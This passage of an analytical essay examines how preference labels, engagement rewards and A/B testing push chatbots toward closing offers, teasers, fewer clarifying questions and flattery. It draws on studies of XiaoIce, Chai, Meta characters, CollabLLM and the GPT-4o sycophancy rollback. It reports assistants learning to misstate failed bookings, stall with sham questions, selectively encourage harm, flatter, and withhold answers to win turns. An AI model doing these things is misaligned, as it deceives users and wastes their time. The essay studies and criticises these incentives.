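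*Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) reproduces a pair from HH-RLHF in which a user says they feel much better when they get drunk. The winning reply suggests deep breaths or mindfulness. In the losing reply, the assistant says it is glad the user is enjoying their alcohol, then ends by asking how they feel when they don't drink. A feature study would count this as a loss for a reply ending with a question, although the question is arguably the best part of the losing reply. Oprea and Bâra also estimate that the words "glad" and "ask" each slightly raised their reward model's score for the losing reply, and that "enjoying" slightly lowered it. But these estimates don't show what the raters thought of the closing question.

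So we don't yet know whether human preference labels reward or penalise closing lines. The HH-RLHF result favours generic closing questions, while Nvidia's instructions for HelpSteer2-Preference disfavour them. None of these studies separately measures the effect of a specific follow-up offer or a teaser.

### What happens to clarifying questions

There is more evidence on clarifying questions, and much of it suggests that preference training discourages them. In the fan oven problem, a rater might compare a reply that says "350 °F" with one that asks, "Does the recipe say 'fan' next to the temperature?" Only the first reply gives an answer. If the recipe does say "fan", the question would have led to a much better result in the next turn, but the rater judges the replies before that turn takes place.

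Zhang and colleagues speculate that this is why assistants in 2024 often guessed what an ambiguous request meant. They proposed "double-turn" labels, for which raters answer the assistant's question, see its next reply, and only then choose. Ties go to the direct answer, so the labels don't reward unnecessary questions.

The researchers tried this on factual questions, using GPT-4 to play users who each had a particular meaning in mind. The test set contained 1,960 questions, 1,172 of them ambiguous, with an average of 3.7 correct answers depending on the meaning. They trained three small models to ask clarifying questions, then trained them further on different kinds of preference labels. The F1 score, which goes up to 100, measures how well the models' answers match what the users wanted.

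| Training | Llama2 7B | Llama3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks first, no preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks first, single-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks first, double-turn labels | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The ordinary reward model, trained on more than 3.8 million single-turn preferences, improved one model, barely improved another and made the third slightly worse. Training with labels that accounted for the next turn improved all three by at least 5 points compared with the same models without preference training.

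In another test, the models could choose whether to ask a question. After double-turn training, the share of the time Llama2 asked one rose from 12 to 56 percent. The increases were smaller for Llama3 (40 to 57 percent) and Gemma (43 to 61 percent), and all three models gave better answers overall. These results show that labels from raters who see what a question leads to can teach a model to ask more often.

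These results don't show that single-turn labels make a model ask less. In the comparison above, the single-turn reward model only ranked clarifying questions against one another, never against direct answers, and the researchers didn't use single-turn labels to train a model that could either ask or answer. The users were also simulated. They answered whenever a question let them clarify what they meant, but a real person might find the question annoying or leave.

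Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, looked more directly at the effect of preference training. They counted three things people do to check that they understand each other: asking for clarification, asking the other person to say more, and acknowledging what they said. They call the second a "followup", which is closer to an open question about the user than to a follow-up offer. They had models write the expert's next message at each point in real teaching, persuasion and emotional support conversations between people. On average, GPT-3.5 asked followups 64 percent less often than the human experts, and it never asked for clarification in two of the three datasets.

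To find out why, they examined UltraFeedback, a preference dataset in which GPT-4 supplied the judgments. Questions appeared in 13.8 percent of the preferred replies and 18.4 percent of the rejected ones. If questions occurred independently in the two replies of a pair, a reply with a question would be preferred over one without about 42 percent of the time. This is a preference against questions in general, because the count includes both closing offers ("Would you like me to draft the email?") and clarifying questions ("Which city do you mean?"). It may therefore extend to closing offers, at least when an AI model does the judging.

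The effects on trained models were smaller and less consistent. Shaikh and colleagues found that training Llama models on a mixture of human preference data made the three behaviours 7.0 percent less common on average with one method and 12.1 percent less common with DPO. Those averages include acknowledgments, so they don't measure questions alone. When the team trained a Mistral model on UltraFeedback, followups in emotional support conversations fell from 20 to 16 percent of messages, while acknowledgments rose. Clarifying questions were rare both before and after training, at 0.5 and 0.9 percent.

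The fall from 20 to 16 percent is also far smaller than the worked example would predict. At a beta of 0.1, a 42 percent win rate would reduce the rate from 20 percent to about 1 percent. Training may have stopped well short of the optimum, or what the model learned from UltraFeedback's general requests may not have carried over to emotional support.

Timing worsened more consistently. As DPO training went on, the Mistral model agreed less and less with the human experts about when to ask for clarification, ask a followup or acknowledge something. Asking more questions wouldn't necessarily fix that. When Shaikh and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to ask more, its followups in emotional support rose from 11 to 42 percent of messages, above the human rate of 28 percent, but their timing still matched the experts' poorly.

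### Why offers and clarifying questions may move in opposite directions

Closing offers and clarifying questions affect raters differently, though a judge that counts question marks would treat them alike. A closing offer comes after the answer, so a rater who chooses that reply still gets the answer. The offer may also make the reply seem more attentive, and people tend to like conversation partners who ask them questions. It adds a line to read and perhaps an unnecessary turn, but this hardly matters to a rater who will never continue the conversation. A clarifying question takes the place of the answer, so the rater sees a reply with no answer and never sees the better one the question might have led to.

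The same raters could therefore increase closing questions and reduce clarifying questions without intending either. The two largest relevant effects in HH-RLHF fit this account, with generic closing questions gaining 8 points and direct advice gaining 7 over clarifying questions. If we took these effects at face value, with a beta of 0.1 and each behavior starting at 20 percent, training would raise closing questions to about 55 percent and cut clarifying questions to about 6 percent. The smaller, conflicting effects in the same dataset are a good reason to doubt these numbers, but the mechanism doesn't require large effects.

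It could also change where an assistant puts its questions. An assistant can satisfy both preferences by guessing first and asking later: "Set the dial to 350 °F. Would you like the setting for a fan oven recipe instead?" The rater gets an immediate answer and a considerate ending. But a user whose recipe says "fan" gets the wrong temperature first and has to recognize the closing offer as a correction. Someone who has learned to skip closing lines may miss it.

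Offers could also make a reply lose. Raters who compare hundreds of replies may tire of the same last line, and under instructions like Nvidia's they should favour the shorter of two equally good replies. Teasers seem even less likely to do well, because a rater checking whether an answer is complete has reason to mark down a reply that hints at information it leaves out. Single-reply labels, unlike rewards based on whole conversations, also give the assistant no credit for getting the user to write back. They would encourage teasers only if raters preferred replies that contain them or the reward model scored them higher.

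### The same reply with and without the closing line

The most direct way to find out whether raters reward or penalize a closing line would be to show them two copies of the same reply, one with the line and one without. None of the studies cited here did this. It would be simpler than the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues because the rest of the reply wouldn't need rewriting.

Each reply would need versions with no closing line, "Anything else?", a specific offer, an open question about the user, and a teaser. Another version should end with a line about as long as the offer that doesn't invite a response, such as "Enjoy your baking, and I hope the cake turns out well." If raters like that version as much as the one with the offer, they probably like the warmth or length, not the invitation. The prompts should range from unit conversions to travel plans, with results reported for each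 type, since an overall average could hide opposite preferences. Half the raters could also be told to prefer the shorter reply in a tie, to show how much that rule changes the result.

The number of comparisons matters because even a small preference can have a large effect. With 100 comparisons, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, too wide to tell 55 percent from 45. A researcher would need almost 800 independent choices for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true preference of 55 percent, and about 4,900 for 52 percent. A 52 percent preference would still be worth detecting because, at a beta of 0.1, it would raise an offer rate from 20 percent to about 36 percent. Raters should have to choose a winner, and the researcher should keep the close calls that other projects discard.

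Reward models could score the same pairs with very little compute. If raters are neutral about offers but the reward models score them higher, the developer can correct the reward model without changing anything about the raters. Bharadwaj and colleagues had some success with this approach for their five features by adding training pairs in which the exaggerated reply was the rejected one. Disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent.

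Some raters should also choose after seeing the next turn, as in the double-turn labels of Zhang and colleagues. They would accept the offer or respond to the teaser, read the reply, and then choose again. If raters prefer a response with a teaser at first but not after they see what it withheld, the change measures the gap between their immediate and reflective preferences. Clarifying questions need this version of the experiment because adding or removing one also changes the answer.

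Finally, a developer could train two copies of the same model, one on ordinary comparisons and one on the same comparisons with the closing lines deleted from every reply. If only the first copy starts making more offers, it learned to do so from the labels. If both do, the increase may come from something that accompanies offers, such as a friendly tone, or from the training method itself.

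## Training on conversation length and user reactions

Raters who compare two replies never have to respond to the closing line, but users can. A developer can build a reward from whether users write back, ask for a different reply, tap a heart or return the following month. This data costs little to collect and comes from real use, but a user may write back either because the answer was good or because it was incomplete.

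### Why a reward per turn favours half an answer

Suppose every reply draws another message with the same probability, p. The user always gets a first reply, gets a second with probability p, a third with probability p², and so on. The expected number of turns is therefore:

1 + p + p² + p³ + … = 1 / (1 − p)

If p, the probability that a conversation continues after each turn, rises from 0.30 to 0.45, the expected length rises from 1.43 turns to 1.82, an increase of 27 percent. In longer chats, a much smaller change in p has about the same effect. When chats average ten turns, p is 0.90, and raising it to 0.92 increases the average to 12.5 turns, or by 25 percent. Someone reading individual replies would probably miss whatever caused such a small change in p.

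Suppose the assistant earns one point per turn, and a user asks for the oven temperature. If the assistant gives a complete answer that includes the fan setting, and 30 percent of users write again after each complete answer, it earns 1.43 points on average. It could instead give only the ordinary setting, add a teaser that one small detail ruins most converted recipes, and reveal the fan setting only if the user asks. If 60 percent ask, the average is 1 + 0.60 × 1.43, or 1.86 points. Withholding the fan setting earns more points whenever the teaser gets more replies than the complete answer would. The assistant loses no points for the 40 percent of users who don't ask and never learn about the fan setting.

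A separate reward for completing the answer helps, but it helps least against the most effective teasers. In this example, answering in full is the better strategy unless the reward for a turn is at least 93 percent of the reward for a complete answer. If 90 percent of users respond to the teaser, that threshold falls to 12 percent, because few people leave without the answer and the extra turns are almost certain.

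### XiaoIce and early rewards for length

Microsoft openly aimed to maximise the expected number of conversation turns per session with XiaoIce, a companion chatbot it released in China in May 2014. Sessions averaged 23 turns. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes each turn as a decision in which the system chooses a reply or a skill, such as music chat or ticket booking, and the user's response supplies the reward.

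The sample chats contain both useful offers and hooks. During a conversation about a singer, XiaoIce asks whether it should send a song, and the user accepts and likes it. When a new user asks whether XiaoIce is human, it replies with a teaser, "you'll know it after chatting with me more", which withholds a fact the user has good reason to want immediately. The examples don't show that the reward produced either line, since Microsoft also designed XiaoIce's personality and many of its skills by hand.

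Zhou and colleagues knew that turns were easy to inflate. They cited studies in which bland replies such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" sometimes lengthened the current conversation. They argued that few people would come back to such a chatbot, and that skills that finish a task quickly build trust even though they shorten the session. They therefore averaged turns per session over one to six months. This only partly solves the problem, because people who quit have no further sessions to include in the average. A hook that drove away half the users could still leave a high average among the rest, so the team also needed its other measure, the number of active users.

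*From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) reports that the longest session in China lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes, with 7,151 turns, and presents such sessions as evidence of XiaoIce's value to users. A session that long could equally be a reason to check on the user.

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, tried a wider set of reward signals. They collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and chatbot replies, then trained new models on the stored conversations. The rewards included positive sentiment in the user's messages, longer conversations, more words from the user, and laughter, which they measured by counting each "ha". They also rewarded the chatbot directly for asking questions.

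Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, one version asked a question every turn and filled each reply to its maximum length, with phrases like "where did you say to me?" Questions earned a separate reward, so this result does not prove that rewarding length produces needless questions. With the penalty, the models kept to more realistic language and became more polite and cheerful.

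The researchers also trained separate models, each on a single reward, and had people rate them on five 7-point scales. The model trained on conversation length scored 13.6 in total, against 15.4 for the one trained on positive sentiment. The margins of error overlap, so the ranking is uncertain, but these ratings give no evidence that length was an especially good guide to quality.

### The Chai experiments

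The clearest test of rewarding continued conversation comes from Chai Research, which runs an app where people chat with AI friends, mentors and fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, turned users' behaviour into labels for a reward model. They compared three kinds:

- **Continuation:** a reply counts as engaging if the user sends at least a set number of further messages.
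- **No retry:** a reply counts as engaging unless the user presses the button for a different one.
- **Stars:** a reply counts as engaging if the user's rating reaches a set level.

They used these labels to train a small reward model and didn't retrain the chatbot, a much larger 6-billion-parameter model that Chai had adapted using novels and other literature. The chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each message, the reward model scored them, and the user saw the one with the highest score. This filtering can't produce teasers if the chatbot never writes them, but it can make them common if the chatbot writes them occasionally. If 20 percent of candidates contained a teaser and the reward model always scored those highest, 59 percent of the replies users saw would contain one.

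Most tests of conversation length ran for about twelve hours on a mixture of new and existing users. With 12 million training examples, filtering by continuation lengthened the average conversation by 51 percent, compared with 21 percent for filtering by retries. The gain grew with more training data and with more candidate replies per message. Adding a one-second delay before each reply shortened conversations by 3 percent, and a two-second delay shortened them by 6 percent. The abstract mentions gains of up to 70 percent, but the largest in the results is 54 percent, from a test that also switched to a different chatbot.

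Retention took longer to measure. For these tests, the researchers followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for thirty days. One experiment compared three reward models with no filtering at all:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retries | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
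| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are all relative changes. If 10 percent of users had been active on day 30 without filtering, a 12.1 percent increase would bring that to 11.2 percent. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so the second and third reward models may have done equally well, but the first probably did worse.

The reward model that lengthened conversations most did the least for retention, about half as much as the one that barely lengthened them. Fewer retries can't explain the difference, since all three models reduced retries by similar amounts. Perhaps some replies that kept a conversation going also left people less eager for another one, but the researchers didn't sort the replies by type, so their results don't show whether the extra messages came from questions, cliffhangers or better stories.

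Chai Research calls retention its "north star metric" and conversation length a cheaper approximation. In the usual procedure that Irvine and colleagues describe, the company tests a reward model for retention only if it beats the previous best on conversation length. Under that rule, the company could have discarded the no-retry model before learning how well it retained users.

The simple formula assumes that p never changes, which doesn't fit Chai's data. On one day in October 2022, half of the conversations had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2 percent had more than 500. With a constant p and the same median, fewer than one in a trillion would be that long. Some users must be much more inclined to continue than others, or people must become more likely to continue as a chat goes on. Because a few long conversations can dominate the average, Irvine and colleagues left those with more than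 100 messages out of their main measure. This made the results more stable but excluded the chats where overuse is most likely.

Meta has since used a similar signal for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes of a reply. They tested five such signals and kept this one and the thumbs-up reaction to help select replies for the next version to imitate. Their main reward still came from trained annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were, because the user behaviour data was noisy even after filtering.

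That is direct evidence that a large company has trained on whether people write back. But it concerns characters that people talk to for entertainment. When someone asks a practical question, a reply that settles it may rightly end the conversation within ten minutes.

Nie and colleagues also describe a check that compares how often a phrase or style appears in chosen and rejected replies, then tracks it through each stage of training. The features they name include emojis, formatting and length, but the same check could detect closing hooks such as questions.

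### Rewarding approval

A developer can train on users' ratings of replies instead of message counts. This removes the direct reward for another turn, but users can only rate what they see.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had simulated users give an assistant's replies the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They repeatedly trained the assistant, a model with 8 billion parameters, to produce more of what these users liked. In one scenario, the assistant tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when the assistant mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. At other times it questioned whether the trip was a good idea, or asked for more details as if it hadn't yet tried to book.

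Those requests for details look like clarifying questions, but the assistant already had what it needed to attempt the booking, and asking them delayed telling the user that the tool call had failed. A judge must see the failed call to classify the questions correctly, because they look helpful from the conversation alone.

The harmful behaviour could also be very selective. In a therapy scenario, the researchers made only 2 percent of users likely to approve of harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving the others appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no change. If hooks developed in the same way, they could be rare on average but frequent for the people most likely to respond to them.

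One attempted fix used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking scenario, this stopped the assistant from lying about its success, but the assistant talked users out of booking instead. Mixing in ordinary safety training also did little to reduce the harmful encouragement in the therapy scenario.

These experiments show what such a reward can produce, but they are much weaker evidence of how often that would happen with real people. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulated reactions were unrealistic. The conversations also lasted only one or two turns. The researchers tried rewards over as many as ten steps, but training was too unstable to cause significantly more harm.

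Evidence from real users followed in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew the flattering ChatGPT update it had trained partly on users' ratings. A Meta study from the same year deals more directly with closing lines. The reward used in that study changed them in the opposite direction from what one might expect.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict when users of Meta's assistant would react to a reply with a heart. They combined this score with rewards for helpfulness and safety, then compared three versions of the assistant, each on at least a million prompts from real users. The version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28 percent more of them than the version trained without the heart score. Compared with that version, both versions trained on hearts ended about half as many replies with a follow-up question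 such as "How can I help you further?"

This happened because people often tap the heart as a conversation ends. Replies containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive one as the average reply. As the weight on hearts increased, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 percent to 2.0 and then 2.8 percent. In some conversations, the most heavily trained version said goodbye after every message, even when the user clearly hadn't finished.

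So a reward from user reactions can reduce conversation-extending moves as well as increase them. But replies with fewer questions weren't always better. In one example, a user says their day is going badly, and the reply with the higher predicted chance of a heart replaces the closing question "What's on your mind?" with a list of resources. Helpfulness scores also fell by 4 percent in the moderate version and 16 percent in the most heavily trained one.

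### Engagement without extra turns

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments*, defined engagement by the user's state at the end of a conversation rather than by amount of use. In emotional support, success meant the user had fully expressed their negative thoughts and feelings. In a charity appeal, it was measured by how much the user agreed to donate, up to $2.

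At each point in a simulated conversation, the method tried several replies and explored how the conversation might continue. Replies that led to better outcomes became the preferred examples for DPO training. After training, the share of simulated users who expressed everything rose from 64 to 80 percent, and the average donation rose from $0.58 to $1.29. Successful conversations stayed about the same length, going from 39.1 to 38.2 turns for emotional support and from 18.7 to 18.8 for the donation appeal.

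A reward based on long-term outcomes can therefore improve the outcome it targets without adding turns. But that outcome may serve someone other than the user. In one training pair, the simulated user thanks the assistant for its information about the charity. The rejected reply is "You're welcome!" In the preferred reply, the assistant continues the appeal by saying it will probably donate $2 and asking, "Would you be willing to do the same?" This is close to a farewell hook, and it relies on a false suggestion that the AI will give money. The reward makes sense for a fundraiser, but the user had reached a natural place to stop.

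For emotional support, the training goal is closer to the user's own. Five people tried both versions of the assistant for a week whenever they needed support. They rated the trained version slightly higher, but 19 valid conversations are too few to settle much. The participants found that both versions asked too many questions, though the trained one asked fewer and more meaningful ones.

### Rewarding the finished task

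CollabLLM starts from the user's task. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, gave a simulated user a goal, such as writing a particular article, and judged each reply by how well the conversation turned out. Their reward has three parts:

reward = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

Tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write, and λ sets the size of the penalty for extra text. A language model scores interactivity from 0 to 1. The researchers estimate the value of a reply by simulating a few more turns after it and averaging the results.

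Like double-turn labels, this gives a clarifying question credit for the answer it makes possible. Suppose a request has two plausible meanings, and guessing the likelier one is right 70 percent of the time. If 90 percent of users would answer a clarifying question and then get the right result, asking raises the success rate by 20 percentage points. Asking is worthwhile if the inconvenience of the extra turn is less than about a fifth of the value of a correct answer. A teaser has no such advantage because the assistant could have given the answer immediately.

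In one coding example, a user asked for a function to split a text file into words. The untrained model assumed the user wanted to remove punctuation and common words. CollabLLM first asked what the user preferred and eventually produced a correct solution. A judge that considered only the immediate reply favoured the untrained model's wrong but complete-looking code. When the scoring included the next two or three turns, CollabLLM's question earned a much higher reward.

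In a test of CollabLLM, 201 people wrote documents with either the trained model, the untrained model, or the untrained model with an instruction to ask follow-up and clarifying questions. Compared with the untrained model without the instruction, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6 percent and reduced the time people spent by 10.4 percent. Compared with the instructed model, it reduced the time by 15.6 percent. The instruction often led to unnecessary questions, while training on the outcome made the questions more useful. However, everyone had to complete at least eight turns, so the study can't show whether people would have finished in fewer.

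CollabLLM also learned to ask some unnecessary questions. On a separate reading test, training raised the rate at which it asked for clarification from 16 to 53 percent on ambiguous items, but also from about 10 to 28 percent on unambiguous ones. Some participants in the writing study also complained that it asked for information they had already given.

The interactivity score may be partly responsible, since it can reward a lively exchange whether or not the task needs one. The cap on the token penalty may also contribute. Once a conversation reaches the cap, further text doesn't increase the penalty, but another question might still raise the interactivity score. Wu and colleagues didn't test whether either feature caused the unnecessary questions. Training one version without the interactivity score and another without the cap would help test this.

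### What a reward assumes when the user leaves

The number of turns a reward looks ahead doesn't determine whether it encourages service or hooks. XiaoIce's measure covered months, and CollabLLM's simulations covered a few turns. It matters more whose goal defines success, whether the user's time counts as a cost, and what the developer assumes when a user says nothing more. The oven example shows how differently these rewards treat the same two conversations:

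| What earns the reward | Complete answer, then the user leaves | Teaser, then the user writes "yes, tell me" |
|---|---|---|
| Another message | Nothing | Full reward |
| No request for a different reply | Full reward | Full reward |
| A heart | Full reward if the user taps it | Probably nothing until the answer arrives |
| Task success minus the user's effort | Success at the lowest cost | The same success at a higher cost |

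*User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on learning from live conversations, treats a reply more favourably if the user continues without correcting it or repeating a preference. A user who answers "Yes, tell me" to an assistant's offer to say more would meet that condition. A satisfied user who leaves sends no next message, so a complete answer that ends the conversation gets no credit.

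*Deep Personalization* (2026) describes an assistant that watches what people do on their computers and offers help. An offer earns 1 if the user accepts it and 0 if they reject it. The system also looks back for times when it stayed silent and the user later got stuck, and treats those silences as errors. This could teach it to make timely offers, but also to interrupt too often. Checking later whether the help was useful would better measure the user's reflective preference.

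*Learning through Discernment* (2026) takes a stricter approach. One model first decides whether a user's reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and only clear verdicts receive a score. Silence and thanks for the assistant's effort don't count. "Yes, tell me" would probably receive no score, which removes the reward for a teaser without penalising it. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) instead has simulated users produce a rating of each reply along with their next message. In principle, such a user could ask for the missing detail and still give the teaser a low rating.

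A follow-up message can also be evidence that the first reply fell short. *UPSHIFT* (2026) assumes that users who send feedback are, on average, trying to get a better next response, though it notes that some follow-ups move the task forward. One method in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* uses follow-ups to rewrite unsatisfactory replies, and the model learns from the improved versions. If a user has to ask, "What about fan ovens?", the rewritten reply could include the fan setting from the start. A reward for continued conversation would instead reinforce the original, incomplete reply because it led the user to ask.

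## Choosing model versions by how often users return

An assistant can become more likely to prolong conversations even if nothing in its training rewards that. This can happen when a company builds several versions, tries them on different groups of users, and releases the one whose users come back most often.

### How selection spreads a trait nobody chose

Suppose a company wants its assistant to answer cooking questions better, so it builds five candidates with slightly different training data. The candidates also differ in how they end their replies, though no engineer planned this, because changing one part of training often affects unrelated behaviour. One candidate ends 17 percent of its replies with a teaser, and another 23 percent. All five pass the company's tests of ability and safety, which don't count teasers. The company then runs an A/B test, releases the candidate whose users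 return most often, and builds the next five from it.

If teasers have no effect on return rates, they become more common in some rounds and less common in others, with no overall trend. If they bring back even a few users, they tend to spread. When the differences between candidates follow a bell curve, the average rise per round is:

rise = ρ × e × s

Here s is the standard deviation of the teaser rate, roughly how far a typical candidate is from the average, and ρ is the correlation between teaser rate and measured return rate. e is how many standard deviations above average the best candidate's return rate usually is, about 1.16 for five candidates.

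If s is 3 percentage points and ρ is 0.2, teasers become about 0.7 points more common per round. Over ten rounds, they would rise from 20 percent of replies to 27 percent, or to 37 percent if ρ were 0.5. A correlation of 0.2 means that teasers account for only 4 percent of the variation in return rates, so an engineer looking at the test results would have little reason to suspect them. Testing fifty candidates instead of five only doubles the rise per round, so the number of rounds matters more than the number of candidates.

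This calculation assumes that each round produces as much new variation as the last and that nobody intervenes. A company that counted teasers could stop the trend by rejecting candidates with too many.

### Paleka's argument

Daniel Paleka, an AI researcher, argued in late 2025 that A/B testing already pushes chatbots in this direction. Paleka reasoned that companies use A/B tests to decide which updates to release, and that these tests mainly measure retention and engagement. Paleka also assumed that an update meant to change one behaviour changes others, and that keeping users by unhelpful means is easier than making the assistant more helpful.

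Paleka compares each release decision to a step of reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 or 0, because the company keeps a change that raises retention and drops one that doesn't. This could favour behaviours such as flattery, follow-up questions after a complete answer, and teaching users less in each session so that they have to come back.

There is good evidence that OpenAI and Meta test updates this way, though both also use other checks before a release. The evidence for Google and Anthropic is thinner. Paleka mentions users who noticed an unfamiliar version of Gemini, and points out that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, often asks people to rate its performance. Such ratings can also influence a release, but they don't measure retention.

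Meta's AI characters provide the clearest evidence of what companies measure. Nie and colleagues compared versions in seven-day A/B tests using two metrics. Engagement breadth is based on how regularly people used the characters during the week, and engagement depth is the average amount of use among those who used them at all. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised engagement, by up to 8.8 percent in breadth and 19.4 percent in depth.

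Depth can rise just because light users leave, as can XiaoIce's average session length. Breadth would then fall, so it makes sense to report both, as Meta does.

Other companies' metrics also count extra turns as success. *SkillChain* (2026), a paper about a shopping assistant, measures how many people click a product or ask a follow-up question, how long they spend on the page, and how often they return. *Sports Agent* (2026) reports that after an update, the share of sessions with at least three questions rose by half and the share of users returning exactly seven days later more than doubled. It presents both as improvements, but it compares July with October, months with different sports in season, so the update may not have caused either change.

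Meta's experience also supports the premise about side effects. Emoji use rose sharply in versions 11 and 12 of its characters. Version 11 was one of the most successful, raising breadth by 4.5 percent and depth by 18.2 percent, so Meta had no reason from the A/B test to reject it. Meta cut back on emojis after version 12, when depth fell by 2.9 percent. In another experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, so that they couldn't be rewarded. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps because the model copied the style of earlier messages, and closing questions could spread the same way.

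The least certain premise is that hooks raise retention more easily than helpfulness does. In a test described in *SERM* (2026), a search model that found more relevant results reduced negative feedback by 1.2 percent but raised 14-day retention by only 0.036 percent. Even a weak hook might have raised retention more, but the test didn't include any hooks, so it can't confirm that.

There is more direct evidence for flattery. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) studied Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. In simulated conversations, a model chose among four possible replies at each turn. Choosing the reply most likely to make the user agree raised the predicted return rate by 1.47 percentage points, almost as much as the 1.54 points from using a combination of 26 signals, including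 insight, appreciation and plans to change. But seeking agreement also led the simulated users to write less and disclose less about themselves. The researchers regard this as a form of sycophancy. The return rates are predictions from another model, which the researchers trust to rank the options but not to measure the size of the differences.

Paleka acknowledges that a single yes-or-no decision per update carries very little information, and doubts that A/B tests had done much to shape chatbots by 2025. This seriously limits the argument, but companies also use A/B tests to choose how they train, and one such choice can affect every later version. Meta switched to a different reinforcement learning algorithm after the new one raised engagement breadth by 1.5 percent in a test. It also found that training on conversations with the latest model instead of earlier ones raised depth by 10.6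 percent.

Something similar seems to have happened at OpenAI. The company trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of replies, according to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article excerpted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025). Early versions trained heavily on this data showed little improvement in science or reasoning, but users loved them. One person who worked on the model said it produced a "wow" bump in daily active users. This success led engineers to keep using the method in later updates, even though some staff had warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe.

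### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case is the flattering ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew within days. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that engineers built many versions of GPT-4o and ran A/B tests on a handful that had done best on intelligence and safety tests. According to four employees, users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

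OpenAI's Model Behavior team also tried the candidates by hand. A team member told the reporters that HH "felt off" because it was too eager to validate users and to keep the conversation going. OpenAI released HH anyway on April 25. That Sunday, it decided to withdraw HH, and it went back to GG, a version from March. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them.

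In its own account, OpenAI also says it launched the model because of positive signals from users, even though some expert testers had said it felt slightly off. The company's behaviour tests looked good and A/B tests suggested that users liked the model, but it had no specific test for sycophancy before release. OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call". Its account doesn't mention daily return rates, which come from the Times's sources, although it lists "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure.

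Training also seems to have played a part, since OpenAI said that the added reward for users' ratings had probably amplified the flattery. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first explanation, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The A/B tests didn't create the flattery, but they gave OpenAI a reason to release the model despite its own testers' doubts. They were also poorly suited to catching the problem, because they measured users' immediate reactions and training had already pushed the model towards replies that people liked in the moment.

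### Flattery and prolonging

The evidence that HH flattered users is strong. Users complained about it publicly, and OpenAI confirmed it, investigated, and traced it to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The evidence that HH also prolonged conversations is mostly the Model Behavior team's impression. Neither account includes a count of HH's closing questions or a comparison of its session length with GG's.

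The higher return rate isn't conclusive either. The same update also changed memory and added more recent information, which could give people good reasons to return. People might also return because they enjoyed the flattery, even if no reply ended with a question.

The thumbs-up reward is also a doubtful explanation for HH's eagerness to continue conversations. Nie and colleagues found that Meta's users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but did give one to the final answer. Many thumbs-ups came at the end of a conversation, among phrases such as "have a good night". Similarly, Meta found that training on heart reactions made closing questions less common. If ChatGPT's users behaved like Meta's, the new reward would have encouraged flattery and goodbyes more than follow-up questions. HH's eagerness may instead have come from other parts of its training or from OpenAI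 choosing it for its daily return rate.

Flattery can also accompany longer conversations, even when the chatbot's replies don't end with a hook. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations in which people had become deeply involved with chatbots. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also tended to last longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient or attributed grand significance to something. These are correlations, and people who were already absorbed may simply have received more such messages.

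### What OpenAI says it measures

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said that the company cares more about whether users did what they came for than about time spent or clicks. It added, "Often, less time in the product is a sign it worked." The company said it also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. OpenAI made a firmer statement in January 2026, when it announced its advertising plans in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

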